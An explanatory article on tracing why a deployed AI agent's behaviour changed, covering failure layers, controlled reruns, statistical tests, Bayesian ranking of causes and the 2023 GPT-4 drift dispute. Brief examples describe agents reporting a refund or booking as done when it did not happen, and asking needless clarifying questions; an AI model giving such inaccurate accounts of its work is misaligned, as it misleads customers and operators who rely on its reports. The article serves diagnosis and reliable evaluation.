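# How to find what caused a change in an AI agent's behaviour

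## The parts of an agent and the seven places to look

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reading their results. Companies run agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork such as loan applications. An agent's behaviour can change after it goes into service. For example, it may start refusing requests it used to accept, lose track of what a customer told it, or finish fewer tasks than it did a month earlier. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives two reasons why the cause is harder to find than in ordinary software. The same input can produce different output from one run to the next. An agent can also carry on after a failure and deliver a wrong result without warning, whereas an ordinary program tends to stop with an error at the point of failure.

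The model is only one part of an agent. Another is the harness, the program that builds the model's input, runs its tools and determines when to stop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent at a given moment into four components: the model's own state, its memory and context, its tools and skills, and the workflow that routes work among them. Any of the four can change while the product's name stays the same.

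### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes "refund this order" about an 80-dollar order. Anthropic uses a similar support task as a worked example. The agent should verify the customer's identity, call a refund tool for an amount of at most 100 and send a confirmation. The shop's records should then show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Now suppose the shop's dashboard shows fewer completed refunds this week than last. Any part the request passes through could have caused the drop.

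The harness first places the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, ahead of the customer's message. If someone edited the refund rule last week to require human approval for anything over 50 dollars, the agent hands the case to a person instead of issuing the refund. Next the harness adds memory, which is what the agent carries forward from earlier in the session or from stored records of past sessions. If a stored record gives a 14-day return window but the shop now allows 30 days, the agent refuses a refund on an order that qualifies.

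The harness then sends the whole input to the model. The model itself may be too weak to work out whether the order qualifies. Or the provider may have replaced the version (the exact model, settings and serving software that answer a request) with one that handles refund rules worse. Safety filters can run before the model, after it, or both. If a filter mistakes the card number in the customer's message for a data leak, it may block the request or trigger a fallback, which sends the request to another, usually weaker, model.

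If the model decides to issue a refund, it writes a tool call, a structured request that the harness executes. The call fails if the refund tool is missing from the agent's list, if its parameters have been renamed, or if the shop's credentials for the payment service have expired. Even a correct call can return a bad result. For example, if the payment service times out and the harness suppresses the error, the agent may mistake the empty result for success and tell the customer that the refund is on its way. For this reason, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, in which a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

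The last place to look is the grader, the program or person that scores the run. Suppose the payment service starts emailing confirmations itself, so the agent no longer calls the confirmation tool. A grader that still requires that call marks the run as a failure even though the customer has the money, and the score on the dashboard drops.

### The seven layers

These points of failure fall into seven layers, a layer being one part of the whole system in which the cause may lie.

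| Layer | What a fault looks like | What it is most easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do when prompt, tools, memory and settings are all in order | The model fails the task however well the rest of the system works. | Prompt, because operators keep rewording instructions for a task that the model cannot do. |
| Memory: what the agent carries forward within or between sessions | The agent acts on an outdated record or lacks something it learned earlier. | Capability, because an agent without the relevant fact looks like one that cannot reason. |
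| Prompt: the instructions in the model's input, above all the system prompt | The agent follows a rule that the operator did not intend, or no longer follows one that the operator removed. | Version, because a prompt edit and a new model can both alter every conversation overnight. |
| Safety policy: trained refusals and outside filters | The agent refuses a harmless request, or a fallback model answers it badly. | Capability, because the user sees only a poor answer or none. |
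| Tool access: the tools, permissions and connections within the agent's reach | Calls fail, return nothing or never happen. | Safety policy, because an agent without a tool often replies that it cannot help, which reads like a refusal. |
| Version: the exact model, settings and serving software | Behaviour shifts at a date when the operator changed nothing. | Capability, because the model's name is the same and only its performance has dropped. |
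| Measurement: the test, the grader and chance | The score moves while the agent's work stays the same. | Capability, because a low score is the usual sign of a weak model. |

The harness has no row of its own because a harness bug affects the agent's behaviour through one of the seven places, for instance by cutting a message out of the context (memory) or garbling a tool's description (tool access).

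The last column is a rule of thumb, but documented cases show the same tendency to blame the model's capability. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports that in 45 to 67% of episodes in a small test workspace, three models repeated a question the user had already answered. This looked like a defect in the models, but it stopped when the harness showed the agent its own previous question, so the cause was what the agent carried forward within the session. The researchers later retrained a model to fix a different fault, and the repeated questions returned, this time because of the model's weights. They concluded that "surface behavior underdetermines the fix", since the same behaviour had come from two different layers in the same project.

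In Anthropic's example of a measurement error, its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found a grader that rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", along with ambiguous tasks and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Measurement errors can also make a model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's report of an Anthropic engineer's experience, describes a newer model that had started adding row limits to its database queries. The limits happened to avoid a defect in the test harness, and much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared once the engineer fixed the defect.

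The seven labels differ in kind. Version, prompt, memory, tool access and safety policy are things that can change, and an investigator can ask when each one did. Capability refers to what the model lacks, and measurement leaves open whether the agent changed at all. Two labels can therefore apply to the same incident. For example, the provider installs a new version that is worse at counting days, and the agent starts to decline valid refunds. The new version caused the loss of capability, so an investigator who writes "capability" in the incident report has described the problem correctly but still has to find its cause.

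Researchers have not settled on one list of labels, and several existing lists leave out some of these places. *Co-Harness* (2026) has a language model read a failed run and choose among ambiguous prompt, tool schema error, missing skill, middleware mismatch, memory overflow and agent error. *AgentAudit* (2026) uses a longer list, which includes planning, memory retrieval, tool failure and attacks, and it can report several contributing causes at once. Neither list includes a changed version or a faulty grader. That is a serious gap for explaining a change, because a single failed run doesn't show how the model or the test differs from last month's.

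It is also easy to confuse a symptom with its cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and separately classified the type of fault, the symptom developers saw and the root cause. Anomalous agent behaviour was the symptom in only 24 cases. The two leading root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and software dependencies that had become incompatible (21.9%), neither of which is a weakness of the model. The sample favours such causes because it consists of closed issues and accepted code changes, and a code change is unlikely to resolve an issue about a model's poor judgement. The study still shows that many faults in an agent can have causes other than the model's ability.

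### What makes a layer the cause

A layer caused a change if restoring that layer, with everything else held the same, restores the behaviour. Suppose a refund agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the investigator suspects a prompt edit. The investigator needs to measure the success rate with the old prompt and with the new one, on the same tasks in the same week, keeping everything else as it is now. If the rate is about 90% with the old prompt and about 70% with the new one, the edit caused the decline. If the rate with the old prompt is 80%, the edit explains part of the decline, or the prompt matters only in combination with another layer. If the release also contained a new model and a new filter, rolling all of it back can't establish that the prompt edit was the cause, even if the success rate recovers.

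The comparison has to be between rates because single runs vary. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Such an agent will often fail at least once in a few reruns even if nothing about it has changed.

The definition also requires someone to carry out the restoration. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue for this requirement when someone claims that an agent failed because of something earlier in its run. A person or model who only reads a finished transcript and assigns a label, they argue, cannot tell a cause from something that occurred alongside the failure. For example, an odd sentence in the new prompt may look suspicious even though the old prompt contained it too.

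If nobody kept the earlier state, an investigator can put a perfect substitute in its place, as *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) does for memory. The agent first answers questions with its own memory system. In a second condition, a perfect retriever searches the records the agent wrote, and in a third, the agent receives perfect context. If accuracy rises from the first condition to the second, retrieval may be at fault. Any rise from the second to the third is the write error, where the answer was in the history but the stored records lacked it or had become unusable. The paper treats the result as evidence for a candidate stage rather than an exact causal breakdown. This is sensible because a perfect component may do better than the original ever did.

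Capability and measurement fit the definition less well. A model that never had an ability has no earlier state to restore, so investigators conclude that the ability is missing when the failure persists after they have fixed every other layer. Even then, the model may be able to do the task and still not do it. Zavattari and colleagues also studied agents that asked clarifying questions about requests that were already clear. In four of five model families, the internal activations represented the request as clear, but the models asked anyway. Shifting one internal value turned 72 to 100% of these questions into actions across the five families. This fixed the behaviour even though nobody had moved that value beforehand, so a working remedy is weaker evidence of an earlier change than it appears.

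To check whether the measurement changed, the investigator can rescore stored transcripts without rerunning the agent. If last month's grader scores this week's transcripts as high as it scored last month's, the new grader caused the drop in scores.

### Layer, step and blame

Much of the research on agent failures looks instead for the step of the trace where things went wrong. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. Huo and colleagues describe traces of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50. Researchers often look for the decisive step, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp define as the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), by contrast, looks for a set of steps that jointly contribute to the failure. Where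 several agents work together, investigators can also ask which agent failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) scores the agent and the step separately, because a guess can be right about the agent but wrong about the step.

Finding the step where a run failed does not identify the layer that caused the failure. Suppose the refund agent declines a valid order at step 6 because it miscounts the days since purchase. The trace looks the same whether the provider changed the model version on Monday or the model has always miscounted. A worse version may also degrade every step slightly, so that no single correction fixes the run. Some investigators build the distinction into their labels. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) reproduces the AgentRx categories, which include misreading a tool's output. The accompanying checklist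 covers whether the agent received relevant output, and whether the main fault was a tool error, an infrastructure failure or a block by an access rule or guardrail.

Blame is a separate question from which step or layer caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it changes the result, and gives it the full score if any one of several replacements turns failure into success. A step can therefore count as responsible even though the agent did nothing wrong there, because an unusually good move would have saved the run. In the case of the outdated return window, the decisive step is the retrieval of the old record and the layer is memory. Whether the fault belongs to the colleague who never deleted the record or to the engineer who let the agent treat old notes as current policy depends on what each was supposed to do.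 Chen and colleagues help with such cases by distinguishing permission to store something from authority for it to influence a later decision. They also note that a record can have no influence until the system retrieves it, so a memory fault may appear on a day when nobody changed anything.

### Where the evidence comes from

An evidence channel is a distinct source of evidence about what the agent did or what changed around it. Investigators of agents have these to draw on:

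- Traces contain the agent's stated reasoning, its proposed and actual actions, and what came back from the environment. What a particular trace holds depends on who set up the logging. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, results and running times, while fewer keep reasoning or permissions. In the OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* standard, the list of tools available to the agent is an optional field.
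- Version fields record which model answered. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, describes separate fields for the model that the operator requested and the model that responded. A difference between the two can expose a fallback.
- Records outside the agent, such as the payment service's own log or the shop's database, show what happened in the world.
- Change records give the date and content of every edit to prompts, filters, tools, model settings and graders.
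- User reports bring in problems that nobody thought to test for, with real examples attached.
- Production monitoring follows rates over live traffic: completed refunds, refusals, failed calls, response times.
- Fixed tests put the same tasks to the agent after each change.
- Split tests on live traffic, which engineers call A/B tests, compare two variants of the agent on real users over the same period.
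- Controlled reruns include replay, in which an investigator runs a recorded case again with one thing changed, and ablation, the removal of one component to measure what changes.
- The agent's own explanation is available on request, and researchers who hold the model's weights can also examine its internal activations.

Few investigators have access to all of these. The shop in the example can read its own prompt history and payment records but cannot inspect the provider's serving software. The provider can inspect that software but cannot see the shop's database.

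## Ranking the possible causes and weighing the evidence

Before looking for a cause, an investigator should check that the agent's behaviour has changed. If the shop tests its refund agent on 200 tasks every month and the success rate falls from 80% to 68%, part of that drop could be luck.

### Testing for a change

If the shop draws a fresh random sample of 200 tasks each month, the two scores are independent and a textbook formula applies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains it for tests of language models. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the true rate. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200), or about 4.3 percentage points. Dividing the 12-point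 drop by 4.3 gives a z-score of about 2.8. By convention, a z-score beyond 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone produces a gap that large in only 5% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3.5 to 20.5 points, so the shop can be fairly sure that the rate fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

If a shop runs the same 200 tasks both times, the two scores are not independent, because an order that was hard to judge last month is probably still hard this month. The differences in difficulty between tasks affect both scores alike and largely cancel out, but the formula above counts them as noise.

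In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend McNemar's test (1947), a paired test that uses only the tasks whose result flipped. Suppose 30 tasks went from success to failure and 6 went from failure to success, which gives the same 12-point drop. If the agent had not changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 30 or more of the 36 being failures would be about 1 in 29,000. The approximate z-score is (30 − 6)/√36 = 4, well above the 2.8 from the unpaired formula. The paired test's advantage is larger when tasks tend to get the same result in both months. If a task's result last month had no bearing on its result this month, about 78 tasks would flip and the z-score would be 2.7.

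An investigator who uses the unpaired formula on a fixed test set can dismiss a real decline as chance, because the formula overstates the standard error. For a model with 50% accuracy whose results flip on 10% of tasks, Kübler and colleagues calculate that the formula's standard error is about 2.2 times too large. In one of their experiments, storing some of a small model's internal values at lower precision reduced its accuracy by only 0.79%, and the paired test detected the loss with a p-value of about 0.00002.

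Both tests assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks are 40 orders in five wordings each, they contain less information than 200 unrelated orders. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The standard error needs the same correction when an investigator runs each task several times and pools the results.

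Small samples can mislead even when a change is real. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times each on a smaller and a larger model. Over all the runs, the larger model was better by 7.1 standard errors, but a comparison of one run on each model would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time. Small samples also often show a change where there is none. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which a new configuration seemed to score 0.300 higher, but both configurations scored 0.800 on every repeat. Averaging over many tasks does not remove the problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a standard set of programming tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points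 depending on which run they picked.

An investigator can easily check a detection method by using it to compare two samples from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind. If the method detects a change, it is underestimating the noise. The number of rates on the dashboard also matters. With 20 independent rates and a 5% threshold, at least one will look significant in 64% of the weeks in which nothing has changed.

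### Updating the probabilities

Suppose the drop is real. The change records show a new model version and a prompt edit in the same month, along with smaller changes to a tool, the memory store and the grader. The investigator sets safety policy aside because refusals have not risen, and leaves out capability because a model does not lose an ability unless something else changes. Each remaining cause gets a prior, which is its probability before the next piece of evidence: version 0.30, prompt 0.30, tool 0.20, memory 0.10 and measurement 0.10. Because the significance test has already accounted for chance, measurement now covers only a faulty test or grader.

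The investigator then restores the old prompt, and the success rate does not recover. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this result on the probabilities. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds that the prompt is the cause are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its odds unchanged. Suppose a failure to recover has probability 0.05 if the prompt is the cause and 0.95 if it is not. The ratio is then 1/19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 0.023, so the probability that the prompt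 is the cause falls from 0.30 to about 0.02.

The test makes the prompt a less likely cause, so the probabilities of the other causes rise in proportion to their priors. Version rises to about 0.42, tool to 0.28, and memory and measurement to 0.14 each. The failed restoration is equally likely under all four, so it doesn't help to choose between them, and version remains one and a half times as likely as tool, as it was before the test.

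The figure of 0.05 assumes that the rerun was large enough to have only a 5% chance of missing a real recovery. If the investigator had compared the two prompts on only 20 tasks each, a test at the 5% significance level would miss a real 12-point recovery about 78% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.78/0.95, or about 0.82, and the probability that the prompt was the cause would fall only from 0.30 to 0.26. A report that "we rolled back the prompt and it made no difference" can therefore be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on how many tasks were run.

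### Choosing the next test

It can make sense to test a less likely cause first if the test is much quicker. Testing the model version might take 10 hours if the shop has to obtain the old model and rebuild its connections to it. Suppose testing the prompt takes 2 hours, the tool 3 hours, and memory and measurement 1 hour each.

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994), in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, worked on this problem for printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. They divide the probability that a repair will fix the device by the cost of the repair, and start with the highest ratio. With two components, repairing component 1 first costs C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ on average, where p₁ is the probability that the first repair works, because the second repair is needed only if the first fails. The opposite order costs C₂ + (1 − p₂)C₁ on average. Repairing component 1 first therefore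 costs less exactly when p₁/C₁ is greater than p₂/C₂. Heckerman and colleagues credit Kalagnanam and Henrion with the proof for any number of components.

| Layer | Prior | Hours to test | Prior per hour | Probability after the prompt test fails | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.30 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Prompt | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tool | 0.20 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
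| Memory | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Measurement | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The rule puts the prompt first and the version last, although both have a prior of 0.30. Testing in this order takes 7.8 hours on average to find the cause, compared with 12.9 hours when starting with the version and working down the list of priors. If the prompt test doesn't find the cause, the version is by far the most likely remaining cause, but the rule still puts memory, measurement and the tool ahead of it.

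The rule gives the order that takes the least effort only if exactly one component is at fault, the effort of each repair does not depend on the others, and the investigator observes nothing between repairs except whether the device works. Repairing the faulty component must also always reveal it, which is close to true here only because the prompt test so rarely misses.

The time needed to test one possible cause usually depends on which others have already been tested. Once an engineer has rebuilt last month's environment to test the old version, restoring the old tools inside it takes almost no extra time. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) extends the theory to repairs that share setup work in this way, but it still assumes that checking whether a repair has worked takes no time. Checking an agent means running another 200 tasks, so the investigator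 should include that time in the hours for each test.

*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) relaxes the ban on other observations by letting the troubleshooter change the configuration, watch what happens and change it back. For example, someone who cannot print over a network can try printing locally to find out whether the fault is in the network. The shop could do the same by restoring its prompt, tools and memory together for one run. If the success rate recovers, the cause is one of those three; otherwise it is the version or the measurement. With the priors and testing times above, an average of 5.5 hours of testing would remain after this run, compared with 7.8 without it, so the run is worth doing if it takes less than 2.3 hours.

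### More than one fault

Both calculations depend heavily on there being only one fault. Suppose the new prompt sends most refunds to a person for approval, and the shop's credentials for the payment service have also expired. Restoring the old prompt then doesn't restore refunds, because the payment calls still fail. The probability of seeing no recovery is close to 1 even though the prompt is at fault, so an investigator who set that probability at 0.05 has wrongly cleared the prompt. It also helps to start from the old state, in which everything worked, and bring back one change at a time, so that each fault shows up without the other hiding it. Real incidents can combine faults, as when three separate product changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 looked like one decline.

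de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, built a program that drops the single-fault assumption. Its candidates are sets of faulty components, so a circuit with five parts has 32 of them, from "nothing is broken" to "everything is broken". Five suspect layers in an agent would give the same number. After each measurement, the program eliminates the sets that contradict the result and updates the rest with Bayes' rule. To choose the next measurement it uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. The best measurement is the one that leaves the least entropy on average, which usually means one that splits the likely candidates about evenly.

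In one of de Kleer and Williams's examples, a diagnosis program gives a high probability to the wrong fault. The circuit has three multipliers and two adders, each with a 1% chance of being faulty. One multiplier and one adder are broken, but their errors cancel at one of the two outputs, so only the other output is wrong. After three measurements, the program assigns a probability of 0.942 to a single fault in a working adder. The fourth measurement proves that a multiplier is broken and that there must be a second fault. After the fifth, the correct pair has a probability of 0.970. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, and that the threshold should be higher if a mistake would have serious consequences. In this example, a threshold of 0.9 would have ended the search at the wrong component.

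Agents are harder to diagnose than this circuit. De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, so two particular faults occur together only once in 10,000 cases. Companies often change several parts of an agent in one release, which makes double faults much more likely than they would be if faults were independent. The program also excludes intermittent faults, which are common in agents.

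If several faults are possible, the ratio rule is also no longer guaranteed to give the order of repairs that takes the least effort, because finding that order becomes intractable. Heckerman and colleagues approximate it by making the repair with the highest ratio, recalculating all the probabilities, and choosing again. This is reasonable for an agent too, provided the recalculation includes pairs of faults whenever a release changed more than one thing.

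### When evidence converges

After the prompt test, the investigator looks at the traces and finds that many of the failed runs contain a timeout from the refund tool. Suppose the probability of finding this is 0.60 if the tool is the cause and 0.15 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the probability that the tool is the cause from 0.28 to about 0.61. A colleague then forwards an automatic summary of the same traces, which also mentions the timeouts. Multiplying the odds by 4 again would raise the probability to about 0.86, but it would count the same evidence twice.

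The second multiplication is a mistake because the summary only repeats evidence from the log. With two pieces of evidence, the second factor should be the likelihood ratio of the second piece given the first. Once the timeouts are in the log, an accurate summary will mention them whether or not the tool caused the drop, so the second ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.61. The same applies to a dashboard that counts errors from the log and to an engineer who has read only the dashboard. The payment service's own records can change the probability, because they could have shown that the calls arrived and succeeded.

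Partial dependence is harder to notice. Developers often ask several language models to judge the same output and treat agreement as confirmation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. They calculate that these ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Three leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, so choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared under a correct test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result, with nine judges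 equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. These models were judging texts rather than diagnosing agents, so the exact figures may not carry over. But models that read the same trace lack the same information and share some blind spots, so their diagnoses are unlikely to be independent.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they ask what causes a disease, and they call their solution triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Agreement is most persuasive when the biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. For example, user reports tend to exaggerate an agent's decline, because complaints attract more complaints, while a fixed test that has become too easy tends to hide it. If both show a decline that began on the same day, neither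 bias can easily explain the agreement. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose the approaches deliberately and in advance. Otherwise, an investigator could keep adding sources of evidence until one confirmed a favourite theory, which would not be triangulation.

### If the priors are guesses

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior probability that a prompt edit broke the agent, so the calculation makes a guess look like a measurement. The 0.30 came from someone's reading of the change records, and another engineer might have written 0.15.

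The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means redoing the ranking with other priors to see what changes. If all five suspects start at 0.20, memory and measurement come first, the prompt third and the version still last. If the version's prior is raised and the others are kept in proportion, the version stays last until its prior passes about 0.49 and comes first only from about 0.68. Leaving the version until last is therefore fairly safe. Beginning with the prompt is less safe, because the prompt takes twice as long to test as memory or measurement and so has to be more than twice as likely to be the cause. An engineer who doubts that it is can check memory first and lose very little time.

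The conclusion that the prompt is an unlikely cause is more robust than the prompt's rank among the possible causes. Even with a prior of 0.60, double the original guess, the failed restoration lowers the prompt's probability to 0.07. An error in the rerun's assumed miss rate matters more. If the rerun would miss a real recovery 30% of the time instead of 5%, the original prior gives a probability of 0.12, about five times the first result.

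Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, found the same pattern in medicine. They added random noise to the numbers in probability networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, then measured how much probability the networks gave to the true diagnosis. Large amounts of noise made only a modest difference. Noise in the links between diseases and findings, which correspond to the likelihoods here, did more harm than noise in the priors. This suggests that an investigator with limited time should estimate how often a test would miss a real cause rather than refine the priors.

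The study gives limited reassurance because Henrion and colleagues generated their test cases from the network itself, so the true disease was always one that the network contained. In an investigation of an agent, the cause may be something nobody listed, and no evidence can raise the probability of a suspect whose prior is zero. Trying other priors on the same five suspects will not reveal the omission. Heckerman and colleagues allow for unlisted causes by including a service call, which passes the problem to someone who can fix any fault at a known price. Their procedure makes the call when 1 divided by that price exceeds every remaining ratio. For the shop, the nearest equivalent is a support request to the model's provider, though the provider, unlike the theory's service technician, may not find the fault either.

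## One model, several scores: ability or measurement

By the summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, were convinced that it had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March and June versions of the model on the same questions. The most striking early result, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, came from asking whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

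The questions were identical and the gap was far too large to be chance, so the new version had certainly caused the answers to change. Many readers went further and concluded that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

### Prime numbers, happy numbers and code

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, disputed that conclusion in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Every number on the list was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%. They gave both versions 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They thought neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. In one March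 answer, the model listed every prime it needed to try against 19,997, then declared the number prime without dividing it by any of them.

In October 2023 Chen and colleagues published a revised version of their paper with 500 composites added to the 500 primes. Overall accuracy still fell sharply, but the breakdown by type of number shows why:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
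| Composites identified correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version answered "composite" almost every time, so it would score about 50% on any list that is half composite. The March version's 84.0% doesn't show that it could do more than recognise even numbers and numbers ending in 5 as composite. The new composites were a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called only these composite and every other number prime would also score about 84%.

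A second task gives better evidence of what changed. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval and told the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and the average reply shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out its working when this prompt asked it to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded in October that the model still had the capability but needed slightly different prompts to show it. The happy-number results are consistent with this, but only a prompt that made the June version show its working again could confirm it.

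For the third task, Chen and colleagues sent the model's code for 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June ones. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped the judge from running it. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, the apparent decline disappeared, with the June version passing 70% and the March version still passing 52%. An 18-point gain on 50 problems falls just short of significance by the unpaired test, so it is unclear whether the June version wrote better code.

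The formatting marks were still a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only. If a company's software passed GPT-4's replies directly to another program, its product would have broken in June, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that telling such a company the model still has the capability is little help. But the distinction affects the repair, because the company can strip the marks or reword the prompt if the behaviour has changed, whereas it needs a different model if the capability has gone.

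### The same model in different harnesses

In 2023 the researchers were testing a chatbot with single questions, but an agent's score also depends on its harness. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much by running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and the report based on it. A program scored the finished files. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and way of recovering from errors.

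For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by between 5.0 and 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, with scores of 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Yet Goose was the best of the seven harnesses for two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash. Someone who judged either Qwen or Goose by the 25.9 score alone would have greatly underrated it.

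The smaller gaps are less certain because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. Given the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found, chance may account for part of a 5-point gap, but it could not plausibly account for a 39-point gap.

### Splitting a score into model and harness

When a model does well in one harness and badly in another, the effect is an interaction, meaning that it appears only in certain combinations of model and harness. To see how to measure it, suppose that model A scores 50 and 70 in two harnesses, and model B scores 60 and 62.

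| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Mean | 55 | 66 | 60.5 |

A model's effect is its mean score minus the overall mean, which is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. The harness effects, calculated the same way, are −5.5 for harness 1 and +5.5 for harness 2. If these were the only effects, model A would score 60.5 − 0.5 − 5.5 = 54.5 in harness 1. It actually scores 50, so the interaction for that pair is −4.5. The interaction is +4.5 for A in harness 2 and for B in harness 1, and −4.5 for B in harness 2.

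Squaring each effect and adding up over the four cells gives the sums of squares:

- model: 4 × 0.5² = 1
- harness: 4 × 5.5² = 121
- interaction: 4 × 4.5² = 81

Together they make 203, which is also the sum of the squared distances of the four scores from 60.5. The model accounts for only 1 part in 203, even though the two models perform differently in each harness. B scores 10 points higher in harness 1 and A scores 8 points higher in harness 2, so the differences nearly cancel in the averages. Which model is better depends on the harness.

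The interaction also has to be larger than chance would produce. Harness 2 adds 20 points to model A and 2 to model B, a difference of 18. If each score came from a separate sample of 200 tasks, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.8 points and the z-score about 2.6. With 50 tasks per score, the z-score would be about 1.3, and the interaction could easily be due to chance.

An interaction between layers can mislead an investigator who restores them one at a time. Suppose a company moves from model A in harness 2 to model B in harness 1, and its score falls from 70 to 60. An engineer runs model A in harness 1, gets 50, and concludes that the new model was an improvement. A colleague runs model B in harness 2 and gets 62, which recovers only 2 of the 10 lost points. Both measurements are correct, but harness 2 raises model A's score by 20 points and model B's by only 2, so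 recovering all 10 points takes both model A and harness 2.

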